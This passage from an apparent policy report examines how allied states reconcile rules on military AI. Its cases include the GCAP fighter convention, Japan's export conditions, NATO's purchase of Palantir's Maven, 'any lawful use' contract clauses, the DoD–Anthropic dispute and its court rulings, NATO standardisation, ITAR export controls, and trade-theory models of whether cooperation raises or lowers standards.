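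This freedom would let each country configure the AI in its own way throughout the aircraft's life. Japan could remove a function, Italy could retrain a model on Mediterranean shipping, and Britain could add its own way of displaying targets. Each could also adapt the AI to changes in its own ethics policy without asking the others, which is valuable for an aircraft that should still be flying decades after 2035.

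Letting partners modify their own models makes shared testing harder, because they can no longer pool their trials once each has made changes. They could avoid much of this loss by leaving a common core unchanged and modifying only separate modules, but a module that feeds data to the core can still affect the core's behaviour.

The same freedom would let one partner add a function that another finds unacceptable. The convention has no clause that would let Japan stop Britain from adding an unsupervised mode after delivery. Japan might have some influence through its transfer rules. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) requires governments that receive Japanese equipment or technology to obtain, in principle, Japan's consent before using it for another purpose. Whether a new mode in a fighter counts as another purpose would depend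 on how the partners defined the original purpose.

### Japan's export rule as a model

On exports, one partner's ethical rule has demonstrably shaped the joint project. Japan restricted arms exports heavily for decades, and in 2022 its plans did not provide for selling the new fighter directly to other countries. In March 2024 the Cabinet decided to allow such sales, partly so that Japan could take part on an equal basis with Britain and Italy. The conditions appear in Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *Cabinet Decision on direct transfer of finished products of the GCAP* (2024):

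- The buyer must have an agreement with Japan that obliges it to use the equipment consistently with the United Nations Charter.
- Japan will not transfer the aircraft to a country where combat is currently taking place as part of an armed conflict.
- The Cabinet must approve each sale, after the usual examination by senior ministers in the National Security Council.

Japan loosened its general arms export rules in April 2026. Its ordinary rules had allowed exports of finished equipment in only five categories, such as rescue and minesweeping. They now permit all kinds in principle, and Japan may send arms to a country in combat in exceptional cases. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) keeps the Cabinet approval requirement and the flat ban on exports to countries in combat for the GCAP fighter. The fighter,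 which Japan is designing with two partners, therefore comes under stricter rules than most arms Japan makes alone.

Seventeen countries had the required agreement in April 2026, including the United States, Australia and India. India could therefore buy the fighter in principle, but Japan would presumably have had to refuse delivery during India's fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. Saudi Arabia, which flies British-supplied Typhoon fighters, did not have an agreement.

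The rule directly covers aircraft that leave from Japan. A British sale of an aircraft with Japanese parts is more complicated, because Japan normally requires its partners to get its consent before they pass on its technology. However, Article 50 of the convention obliges each partner to support the others' exports as far as law and national security allow. If a partner has concerns, the three must begin high-level consultations. This article probably reflects experience with the Typhoon, which Britain built with Germany, Italy and Spain. Germany blocked further British sales to Saudi Arabia for several years, until January 2024.

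Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2026) explains that if a buyer broke its promise and used Japanese arms for aggression, the government would strongly demand that it stop using them and could withhold the parts needed for maintenance.

Partners could write a rule on human control in the same form. A seller could supply an aircraft's autonomous functions only to states that have agreed in writing to keep a person involved, require consent before anyone changes the modes, and withhold software updates from any state that breaks the agreement. Japan's rule is fairly easy to apply because anyone can check whether an agreement exists and whether a country is at war. An AI rule would also need access to the aircraft's logs, because otherwise only the buyer's air force would know which mode its pilots had selected.

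More states may soon have to accept these terms. The three ministers discussed Canada's role as an observer in July 2026, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-UK-Italy Trilateral Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Any new member would need the unanimous consent of the existing ones, so each could ask about AI before admitting it. *NTE 2026/19* (2026), a notice from Britain's Export Control Joint Unit, added supply-chain destinations to the programme's general export licence in September 2026, so more countries may hold parts and data for the aircraft.

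### Uncrewed escorts and American research

The new fighter will probably fly with uncrewed aircraft, which raise sharper questions about control than the fighter does because they have no pilot on board. Britain's House of Commons Defence Committee wanted the programme to be flexible enough for both AI and uncrewed aircraft, according to the January 2025 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Global Combat Air Programme* (2025). The convention covers whatever work the three states deliver through their joint organisation and does not mention escort aircraft. Japan's Ministry of Defense plans to research an uncrewed combat support aircraft to accompany the fighter, possibly through international cooperation.

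Japan has also turned to the United States for this work. According to Breaking Defense, DoD welcomed the fighter programme when it began in December 2022, even though no American company led it, and Japan and the United States had started discussing autonomous systems. A year later, they agreed to research AI together for uncrewed aircraft that could fly alongside the new fighter.

The rules could be unusually mixed if an escort uses AI that Japan developed with the United States but takes orders from a fighter that Japan developed with Britain and Italy. Britain and Italy would have no say over the escort's AI, even though they might want to buy the escort or have their pilots fly beside it. Japan and the United States also disagree about lethal unsupervised modes.

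The two governments have not published how the research handles this difference. Software that keeps an aircraft in formation or avoids collisions creates no difficulty, because it does not choose targets. The governments cannot avoid the question once the AI decides which target to attack. Because the research began before Japan's June 2025 guideline, the Japanese ministry probably decides case by case how far the guideline's reviews apply.

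Progress may also be too slow to have required a decision. An official at the ministry, writing in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), mentions extensive research on using AI to help crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together. But Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, judges Japan's practical progress on military AI modest, with most work so far on institutions, procedures and experiments. He adds that partners have worried about Japan's information security, partly because of Chinese hacking of its defence network, and that the guideline was meant partly to reassure them. If the worry persists, the United States may hesitate to share the data that Japanese reviewers need to approve a joint system.

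### Australia's aircraft and undersea vehicles

Australia instead develops systems at home with the local branches of American companies. Boeing Australia builds the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed aircraft, and Anduril Australia builds the Ghost Shark, a long-range undersea vehicle for surveillance and strike. The government committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet of Ghost Sharks in September 2025 and another A$1.4 billion to the Ghost Bat that December, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*.

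These are mainly national programmes, so there is no treaty between partners to interpret. Australian rules govern the design of the Ghost Bat, and an ally that wants the aircraft has to judge it as a buyer. It is still the closest real counterpart to the escort jet. Australian Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told the parliamentary inquiry in November 2025 that "we always have a person in control of it". A person can direct it from a ground station or another aircraft.

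Hogan called the Ghost Bat "semi-autonomous", referring to how the aircraft moves. American policy uses the word to describe who selects the targets. The aircraft may also fit the American definition, but an American official can't tell that from Hogan's use of the word. The difference became more important in December 2025, when a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a missile in a trial.

Hogan reported more than 100 flights and about 170 flying hours, but he gave no failure rate and no results for recognising targets.

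Australia has promised in published plans to conduct a weapons review of every autonomous system before its forces use it. An Australian parliamentary inquiry received limited evidence on how the defence department complies with international policy, but was satisfied that it does. Its members said they did not know the full list of systems the department intended to buy, and recommended that the government make sure its rules on autonomous systems are fit for purpose. These limits matter to any ally that relies on the Australian Parliament's oversight as a guarantee.

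In October 2023 the Australian and American leaders said they would explore working with Japan on uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighters. In January 2024 Australia and Japan announced joint research on robotic and autonomous systems for undersea warfare. Neither announcement included rules on human control. If the research leads to a joint product, Australia's Accountable Officer could choose the control model for an Australian version, but Japan's ban would already have limited what Japanese engineers could contribute.

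### India's projects

India's cooperation with the United States started with smaller, better-defined projects. In July 2021 the two defence ministries signed an agreement to develop a prototype drone that an aircraft can launch in flight. The agreement covered design, demonstration and testing, so the two sides at least had to agree on what the prototype should do, although they did not publish a threshold for accepting it.

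On 13 February 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance, which aims to expand industrial partnerships and production in the Indo-Pacific. They also welcomed a partnership between Anduril and the Indian company Mahindra to develop and produce maritime systems and AI-enabled defences against drones. They did not address human control, testing or bias in their joint statement.

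The alliance is between industries, so the first agreement on these points may be a contract between two companies. DoD's directive does not bind an American engineer working for Anduril unless DoD is the customer, and India's framework for trustworthy AI has no heading for human control. The published statement does not require the companies to design systems that an operator can supervise, although the Indian forces could demand this when they buy.

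Defence against drones is probably the easiest place to leave the question open for now. The targets are machines, and an operator can watch the system from beside it, so all six parties would probably accept a supervised version. Distinguishing civilian from military drones is harder, since a farmer's or a journalist's drone may look much like a military one. An Indian buyer would need evidence of how the software performs near India's own towns and borders. The ten-year framework that the two governments signed in October 2025 improves interoperability but does not settle who must supply that evidence.

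India's work with other partners has had less to do with decisions about using force. In 2025, India and Australia began a three-year project on tracking submarines and undersea vehicles with sensors towed behind a ship. India and Japan began research on robotics and uncrewed ground vehicles in 2018, studying navigation with cameras. The vehicle builds a map from its camera images and works out its position on that map, so it can keep going when satellite signals are weak or jammed.

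The India–Japan project avoids a clash because both governments can accept camera navigation. The same software could later steer an armed vehicle, however, and the two states' rules would then diverge. Japan's transfer policy may provide a safeguard. If an armed Indian vehicle relied on Japanese technology from the project, India would in principle need Japan's consent to use that technology for a new purpose, and Japan could make human involvement a condition.

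## Suppliers and common standards: whose rules come with the product

Japan can attach conditions to technology it shares with India because it controls that technology. A state that buys finished software usually lacks that control, because the seller has already chosen the labels for targets, the score at which the software flags something and the information on the officer's screen. Two allies that would argue for months over these points in a joint programme may never discuss them if they buy the same product. A technical standard can have a similar effect, because engineers who build to it do not have to reopen the questions it covers. Both can settle a clash of rules without negotiation between the allies, but a buyer may discover only later what it has accepted.

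### NATO's purchase of Maven

The clearest public example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which DoD began in 2017 to have software search drone video for objects such as vehicles. American combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, already used the system heavily when NATO chose it, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

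NATO's technology agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the members agreed to buy it without a competition. The procurement took only six months, making it one of the quickest in NATO's history. A representative of SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters, said nine NATO countries were already using Maven.

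The Maven Smart System combines data from drones and other sources on a shared map. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), published by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes it as the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system. When NATO announced the purchase, it mentioned large language models and listed targeting among the tasks the system would improve. Maven does not fire weapons, so it falls into the same category as the target-recommendation tools that only some partners' lawyers would review.

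NATO has published little about who may configure the software. Palantir developed and implemented it, NATO's agency signed the contract, and Task Force Maven, a SHAPE unit directed by a US Army colonel, has managed its introduction. Staff at the headquarters presumably choose what data to load and how to arrange their own work. Public accounts don't cover who picks the AI models, who sets the score at which an object becomes a possible target, or whether a member state can object to either choice.

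National configurations are also harder to arrange in a headquarters than in an aircraft. Military software often gives users different permissions, so NATO could in principle block a function for officers from one country. But those officers would still work on plans that their colleagues had made with the blocked function.

### How NATO applied its principles

NATO's principles cover any AI that the alliance considers deploying, so they applied to Maven before the contract was signed. The public record contains no assessment of Maven against them. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, after meeting all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. It also received security accreditation for classified networks, which allows NATO to use it for exercises and missions.

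Security accreditation concerns the protection of information, so it is not evidence that the software identifies vehicles reliably or makes equally few errors on NATO's northern and southern flanks. The requirements may have included such tests, but NATO appears not to have published them. A member that wants to know how the reliability or bias principle was met must therefore ask through official channels, and outsiders can only infer that some checks took place.

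The users were also still learning. In March 2026, three months before NATO declared the system fully operational, it was already installed at SHAPE and at a joint command in the Netherlands. That month, a deputy commander of another joint command told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." The same could be said of any new tool, but NATO's reliability principle calls for well-defined uses, and his remark suggests that officers were still working out suitable uses while NATO was approving the system.

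### Who else buys from the same supplier

The United Kingdom announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 that covers AI for military planning and targeting, and Australia's defence department has also bought the company's software. There is much less public evidence about whether the Japanese and Indian defence ministries use it. A common supplier makes it easier for customers to exchange data, and it lets one company's design choices influence several armed forces. Their installations are not one shared system, though, because each customer can load different data and models.

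*Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Germany's armed forces are not using the Palantir software. German officers posted to NATO headquarters will presumably encounter it anyway. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reports that other European defence ministries are also looking for ways to depend less on Palantir and on American technology in general.

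Palantir has tried to reassure them by saying that neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven, Seyfferth reports. If that is right, it removes the most dramatic risk but not the more ordinary ones. If the supplier stopped providing new models, security fixes or engineers, the system would keep working for a while, but its quality would decline.

### What "any lawful use" means for an ally

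Suppliers often limit how their AI can be used, usually through a usage policy that the customer accepts with the contract. To keep these limits out of American defence contracts, Hegseth's January 2026 memo required every DoD contract for AI services to include the words "any lawful use" by 8 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight warned in a briefing for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, that the requirement could conflict with the acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI.

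The clause limits what a supplier may forbid but does not repeal DoD's own rules, so Directive 3000.09 still governs an autonomous weapon that contains a commercial model. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* interprets the clause to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to any use of force. That interpretation is slightly too broad while the directive stands, but the supplier can no longer insist on restrictions beyond the law, and DoD can change the remaining ones by itself.

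For DoD, "lawful" presumably means lawful under American law, including the treaties that bind the United States, as the department's lawyers interpret it. An ally has to apply its own law, which can give a different answer. American staff could lawfully use a model to help plan strikes with cluster munitions, while British, Japanese or Australian staff who did the same would break a treaty. Surveillance raises a similar problem, because American constitutional protections generally do not cover foreigners abroad. Monitoring a British city might be lawful for an American agency but not for a British one.

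An ally that buys the same model does not automatically get the same terms either. Its position depends on how it obtains the model, and the table shows the likely position for each route, inferred from how such sales normally work.

| How the ally gets the model | Who contracts with the supplier | Whose law decides what is "lawful" | Who approves a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| It buys directly | The ally | The law named in the contract, and the ally's own | The ally, if the contract gives it that right |
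| It buys through the US government | DoD | American law for DoD's contract, and the ally's own for its forces | DoD, unless the sale agreement gives the ally a say |
| NATO buys for its headquarters | A NATO agency | Contract terms not public; each member's own for its forces | Not public |
| It receives only the model's output | DoD | American law for producing the output, and the ally's own for acting on it | DoD |

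A supplier could keep limits for a British customer that it had dropped for DoD, so the same model would have fewer permitted uses in Britain even if British law allowed them all. Alternatively, an ally might receive a model without supplier limits and need to write its own. Japan's ban on developing lethal weapons without human involvement would still apply, but its defense ministry would have to enforce the ban without the help of supplier limits.

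### Who controls the next version

NSPM-11 goes further than the January memo. Besides the ban on unapproved changes to systems that American forces depend on, it requires that no company be able to disable or degrade such a system, or prevent its use, without federal approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* calls this the most striking provision, because a company could not withdraw a deployed model over safety concerns. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements.

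Allies may benefit indirectly from the rule. American officers in NATO headquarters depend on NATO's Maven, so a supplier that switched it off could breach its obligations to Washington. Read literally, however, the rule could also require American approval when another NATO member asks Palantir for a material change to a system that Americans use. The rule applies to companies, so it would not stop the US government from ordering a change itself.

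The technology gives a buyer some protection that does not depend on the contract. In the lawsuit between DoD and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of how Claude ran on military systems. Anthropic could not see DoD's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The model was static, and Anthropic had to train a new one to replace it rather than update it like ordinary software. An ally that runs a model on its own computers under the same arrangement need not worry that the supplier will change it without notice, but it has no such assurance if the model runs on the supplier's servers.

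Complete replacement makes testing harder, however, because an ally has to treat every new version as a new system. Hegseth's memo makes it a primary purchasing criterion that suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Suppose a supplier releases a model every three months. DoD fields it one month later, while an ally that does its own tests and legal review needs five months. The ally is always four months behind, so the two never use the same version, and for one month in every three the ally is two versions behind. If L is the ally's delay relative to DoD and I is the interval between releases, the share of time in which both use the same version is:

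1 − L ÷ I, or zero if L is longer than I

With one release a year, the same four-month delay would leave them on the same version two-thirds of the time. When their versions differ, two officers in a combined operation could ask the same question and receive different answers, and neither state could add the other's test results to its own. Partners could shorten the delay, L, by accepting American test evidence. They could also agree to keep one version for the length of an operation, though DoD would have to give up some speed.

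### The dispute between DoD and Anthropic

In 2018 Google left Project Maven after protests by its employees. The dispute over Anthropic was a more serious test of whether a supplier can set limits on military use, because the company wanted to keep selling.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 DoD gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's policy for DoD allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, before Hegseth's memo, DoD told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

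Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so a lawful use might still be harmful. Anthropic considered its limits on these uses part of its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

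DoD objected mainly to letting Anthropic decide which uses were allowed. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, DoD's lead negotiator, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if DoD called the company for permission in real time. An officer in the middle of an operation would hardly have time for that call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had told DoD that the company did not object to that use.

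Part of this disagreement is more about evidence than authority. Anthropic's policy excluded uses that Claude was not developed for or that the company considered it unready for. A British assessor would read this as describing the model's operating domain, and would want to know it even if the contract dropped the ban. DoD could have removed the restriction and kept the warning about unsuitable uses. An ally that buys a model on "any lawful use" terms should ask the supplier for this information separately, since the contract may not include it.

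Anthropic refused DoD's terms by the 27 February deadline. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as DoD up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive systems. He also barred any contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from doing business with Anthropic.

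Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 partly as a response to this dispute, meant to keep other companies from imposing similar limits. The memorandum's threat to end contracts gives suppliers a strong reason to accept DoD's terms from the start.

### What the courts have decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which have reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, had denied it a fair process, and had no legal power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She noted that DoD had evaluated each Claude model before use. She also noted that, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had described the two sides as "very close" to a contract. She added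 that DoD was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different statute. According to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The majority found "ample support" for the decision, as quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

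The two courts also disagreed about the restrictions. Lin found that the policy for DoD was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The appeals court's majority gave weight to restrictions in the product. A model's training can make it refuse requests. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Deleting a contract clause does not retrain the model, so a buyer has to check both the contract and the model's behaviour.

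On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government. Until the court decides, one designation stands and the other is unlawful.

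### Whether the dispute affected allies

There is no public evidence that an allied force lost access to a system it was using. If one had, it would most likely have been through Maven. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the American version of Maven had integrated Claude, but it is not public whether NATO's version did. According to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), Palantir's technology chief said in October that DoD had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact. He was assessing his own company's product, and he published no comparison of error rates before and after the change.

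If NATO's version did use Claude, and Palantir replaced it there too, members would have received a different model because of an American contract dispute they had no part in. British rules would require fresh assurance after a change that large. Nobody outside NATO can tell whether this happened.

As worded, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic would also have stopped a British or Japanese company that supplied DoD from buying Claude, even for work on its own government's systems. Lin blocked the ban in the spring with a temporary order and ruled in August that it exceeded Hegseth's authority. Companies that sell to several governments may still prefer to remove a disputed model from their product for all customers, because that is cheaper than maintaining two versions.

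### How NATO makes a standard

A company's product can become the common rule simply because enough states buy it. A NATO standardization agreement, known as a STANAG, needs the members' consent. It usually goes through these steps:

1. A member or a NATO body proposes a standard, and a senior committee decides whether the alliance needs it.
2. A working group of national experts writes the technical text, normally as a separate publication that the agreement refers to.
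3. Each member decides whether to ratify the agreement. It can accept the whole text, accept it with reservations that identify the parts it will not follow, or decline.
4. Once enough members have ratified, the NATO Standardization Office issues the agreement.
5. Each member that ratified puts the standard into its own orders, equipment and contracts.

NATO also issues recommendations, which members can follow without ratifying anything. Even a ratified agreement takes effect only through national action, much like the AI principles. Members can ratify a standard with reservations, which makes agreement easier, but two members that have ratified the same standard may then be unable to work together on a point one of them excluded.

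Existing agreements on drones settle technical questions but not ethical ones. STANAG 4586, on control systems for uncrewed aircraft, defines five levels of interoperability. At the lowest, a force receives another's drone data second-hand. At higher levels it receives the data directly, controls the sensors and flies the aircraft, and at the highest it also launches and recovers it. One state could therefore take over an ally's drone in flight even if the two have not agreed on who must approve an attack.

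An AI standard could start with a similarly modest step, such as a common format for labelling AI-selected targets. The label could identify the software and show its confidence score and the conditions in which it was tested. Each member could apply its own threshold to the same information, so members would not have to agree on whether 95 or 99 per cent reliability is enough. Hegseth's strategy also favours modular open architectures, in which a customer can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. An ally could use such an architecture to install its own recognition model in a common system, if the supplier allowed it.

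NATO standards would not cover all six parties, because Australia, Japan and India are not members. They can adopt many of the published standards but have no vote on them. All five countries take part in the international civilian committee that writes AI standards for ISO and the IEC, the two main global standards bodies. That committee is useful for shared terms and test methods but does not write rules for targeting.

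### The unfinished certificate

NATO's defence ministers created the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to help members apply the alliance's AI principles. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI that was meant to be easy for industry and institutions across the alliance to use. It planned to turn principles such as governability, traceability and reliability into concrete checks, and expected to finish by the end of 2023.

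NATO appears not to have published a finished certification standard. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing AI, which suggests that members still lacked a common way to check whether a system met the principles. The board may have produced restricted guidance. But when NATO bought Maven, two years after the work on certification began, a company that wanted to certify a product still had no public text to follow.

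Certification would have to settle questions that the principles leave open, including whether the manufacturer, a national laboratory or NATO does the checking and how long a certificate remains valid. A certificate for Maven as a platform would provide little information about a recognition model that Palantir installed the following month. A certificate for a particular model would be more informative but would expire when the next version was released.

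A strict certificate could save assessors and lawyers work by guaranteeing that certain evidence exists in a known format, but even that would not replace national approvals such as Britain's.

### What export controls let a buyer inspect and change

A buyer whose contract promises full access may still need permission from the US government. The State Department controls military goods and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department applies separate, often looser rules to products with both civilian and military uses. Ordinary commercial AI would usually fall under the Commerce rules, while features built specifically for weapons could fall under ITAR.

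Under ITAR, an American company normally needs approval not only to ship military equipment abroad but also to give foreigners the information required to design, test, maintain or modify it, or to help them do so. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to retrain a targeting model alongside Japanese colleagues. The buyer generally needs consent to pass the item to another country or use it for a different purpose. The licence can also restrict which nationalities on the buyer's staff may see the data, which is awkward for a multinational test team.

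The F-35 fighter shows how much control a supplier can keep, even over states that helped pay for the aircraft. In 2009 the Pentagon said it would not share the source code with any of its partners. It planned instead to produce and distribute software upgrades from a facility in the United States. Partners could report a fault, but they could not read the code to find the cause or change the code.

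Since September 2024, approved organisations in the AUKUS countries (Australia, Britain and the United States) have been able to exchange many items controlled under ITAR without individual licences, although some technologies are excluded. Japan and India have no equivalent exemption. Two partners that buy the same American system can therefore have different rights to examine it, even if they paid the same price and signed similar contracts.

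A buyer without the code can still test the product on images from its own waters and count the errors. This would show that the ship classifier mistakes wooden fishing boats for warships, but it might not show why. Correcting the mistake could require data or tools that the licence does not cover, in which case the buyer might only be able to adjust the cut-off score.

Customers may also need permission to compare test results with each other, because detailed performance data on a military system can itself be controlled information. Britain and Japan might each lawfully hold the same test file and still need American consent to discuss it. When the licence is drafted, buyers can ask for the right to exchange results, adjust settings and retrain the model. The licence would have to name the countries involved, so a partner that joined later, such as India, would need a new approval before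 it could see the others' results.

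## Whether working together raises or lowers standards

Joint development has already led Japan to loosen one written rule, its policy of not selling the new fighter directly to other countries. The fighter's export conditions are still stricter than those for most arms Japan makes alone.

Standards can also change in ways that no document records. A government's written policy may stay the same while its teams test less, or while it comes to depend so heavily on a partner that it can no longer refuse the partner's system. Written policy is by far the best documented, because governments publish it. Evidence on practice is patchy, and a government's ability to refuse is hard to assess until it tries to do so.

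### What research on trade predicts

Critics of free trade feared a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. Researchers also call this the Delaware effect, after the US state whose manager-friendly company law led other states to loosen their own rules to compete. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite, which he called the California effect. Firms must meet the rules of a large, strict market to sell there. Once they have paid to do so, they often want the same rules at home, because a single product is cheaper to make and competitors who have not adapted lose ground.

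Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, reviewed the research that followed and found little support for a general race to the bottom. They concluded that the California effect is most likely when:

- the rule concerns the product itself rather than the way a factory makes it;
- the stricter country has the larger market;
- adopting the rule costs little compared with the value of access to that market;
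- a country's main export market has significantly stricter rules than its own.

Buyers cannot tell whether steel came from a dirty furnace or a clean one, so they put no pressure on the dirty producer. The European Union has often raised its common rules for products, such as limits on car emissions, close to the level of its greener members, but its common rules for how goods are made have often stayed near what most members already required.

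Partners that share a military AI system can inspect the finished product, such as an aircraft's modes and logs, and refuse it. The development process, including the number of trials, the origin of the training data and efforts to reduce bias, is harder for them to inspect. Cooperation should therefore raise standards for what a system can do more easily than standards for how its makers prove that it works. The public record fits this fairly well. Japan's export conditions apply to the finished fighter, but the fighter treaty leaves approval of the aircraft to each state, and NATO has not published the certificate that its review board planned.

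Whether a powerful state accepts its partners' standards also depends on how much it would have to give up. When Europe restricted furs from animals caught in leg-hold traps, the United States made some inexpensive changes. It refused to change its rules on beef hormones, which would have been expensive, even though it lost an important export market. A powerful ally will probably likewise accept requests that are easy to meet, such as a common log format, and resist those that require a larger sacrifice, such as giving up an unsupervised mode.

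The effect can also lower standards. Vogel and Kagan cite a study of Canada by Hoberg and colleagues, who thought the country fortunate that its largest trading partner had relatively strict rules. They argued that the pressure would have been quite different if most of Canada's exports had gone to Mexico. The United States has itself sometimes exported looser rules, for instance in finance. America's allies were similarly fortunate from 2020 to 2024, when the country that supplied much of their military technology also led in writing principles for it.

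### Where defence differs from a market

A car company that fails California's tests loses customers, but an ally that refuses an American system may worry about losing American protection. Refusal is therefore riskier than in ordinary trade, especially for states that could not defend themselves alone. Defence ministries also write the rules for the products they buy, so no outside regulator oversees the purchase. Secrecy weakens the kind of public pressure that helped to tighten environmental rules, because campaigners and journalists can measure the smoke from a factory but cannot inspect a targeting model.

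A government may also loosen a rule because it fears losing a battle, even if no partner has asked it to. Anyone who blames an alliance for a lower standard therefore has to show that the threat from the enemy would not have lowered it anyway.

Militaries have a reason to test weapons even when no partner insists, because a badly tested weapon can kill the soldiers who use it. Steelmakers have less reason to limit their smoke, which harms their neighbours. However, officers under pressure to field a weapon quickly may discount dangers they cannot see.

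### When a strict partner gets its way

A partner that insists on a stricter rule is in effect threatening to leave. The others will accept the rule if meeting it would burden them less than losing the partner's money, data and forces. The strict partner will hold out if it values the rule more than what it would lose by leaving.

| | Strict partner would rather leave than give in (R > E) | Strict partner would rather give in than leave (R < E) |
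|---|---|---|
| Others would rather accept the rule (C < V) | The common standard rises | Depends on who gives way first |
| Others would rather lose the partner (C > V) | The partner leaves or opts out | The common standard falls |

If a strict partner brought £2 billion to a programme and its rule cost the others £300 million in separate software and extra tests, they would probably accept the rule. If the rule meant giving up a function they valued at £5 billion, they would let the partner leave or wait for it to give in. A legal bar strengthens the strict partner's position because the others know its government cannot lawfully trade the rule away.

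The same reasoning gives each mechanism a prediction that the public record can support or contradict:

| Mechanism | Direction | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A partner has a veto, a large share of the money or a legal bar | Up | The shared product leaves out the disputed function or separates it |
| States copy a leader | Up, if the leader is strict | Similar wording appears soon after the leader publishes |
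| The strongest partner sets the pace | Down, if it values speed most | Allies work faster first and change their written rules later |
| Leaving is expensive | Down | Strict partners seldom refuse, and only on minor points |
| Many states must agree | Down | The text is vague, and gains few signatures if it is not |

Small groups should find it easier to agree on strict rules. Vogel and Kagan describe research on banking which found that a few financial centres could gain from common capital rules even without others, and that others then had reason to join. By this logic, three countries developing a fighter together are more likely to agree on a demanding test than 85 governments at a summit.

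### How the principles spread from 2020 to 2024

NATO adopted its principles 20 months after DoD adopted its own. It wrote that it had based them on "Allied approaches" and that they were meant to give members the coherence they need to operate together. It also described them as a baseline and acknowledged that some members already had principles. The baseline therefore raised the written standard of members that had none, without lowering anyone else's.

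Small states gained the most from working through NATO. Before NATO acted, Stanley-Lockman suggested that several smaller allies might be waiting for a multilateral view, to avoid spending resources on national principles they would later have to rewrite. Without the alliance, many of them would probably have had no text on military AI in 2021. France did not need NATO's prompting. Its armed forces ministry published a report on defence AI in 2019, before DoD had any principles, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania student project commissioned by a United Nations research institute.

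Copying also spread to states outside the alliance. HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025) records that Singapore's defence ministry set out four preliminary principles in 2021. Singapore joined DoD's AI Partnership for Defense two months later.

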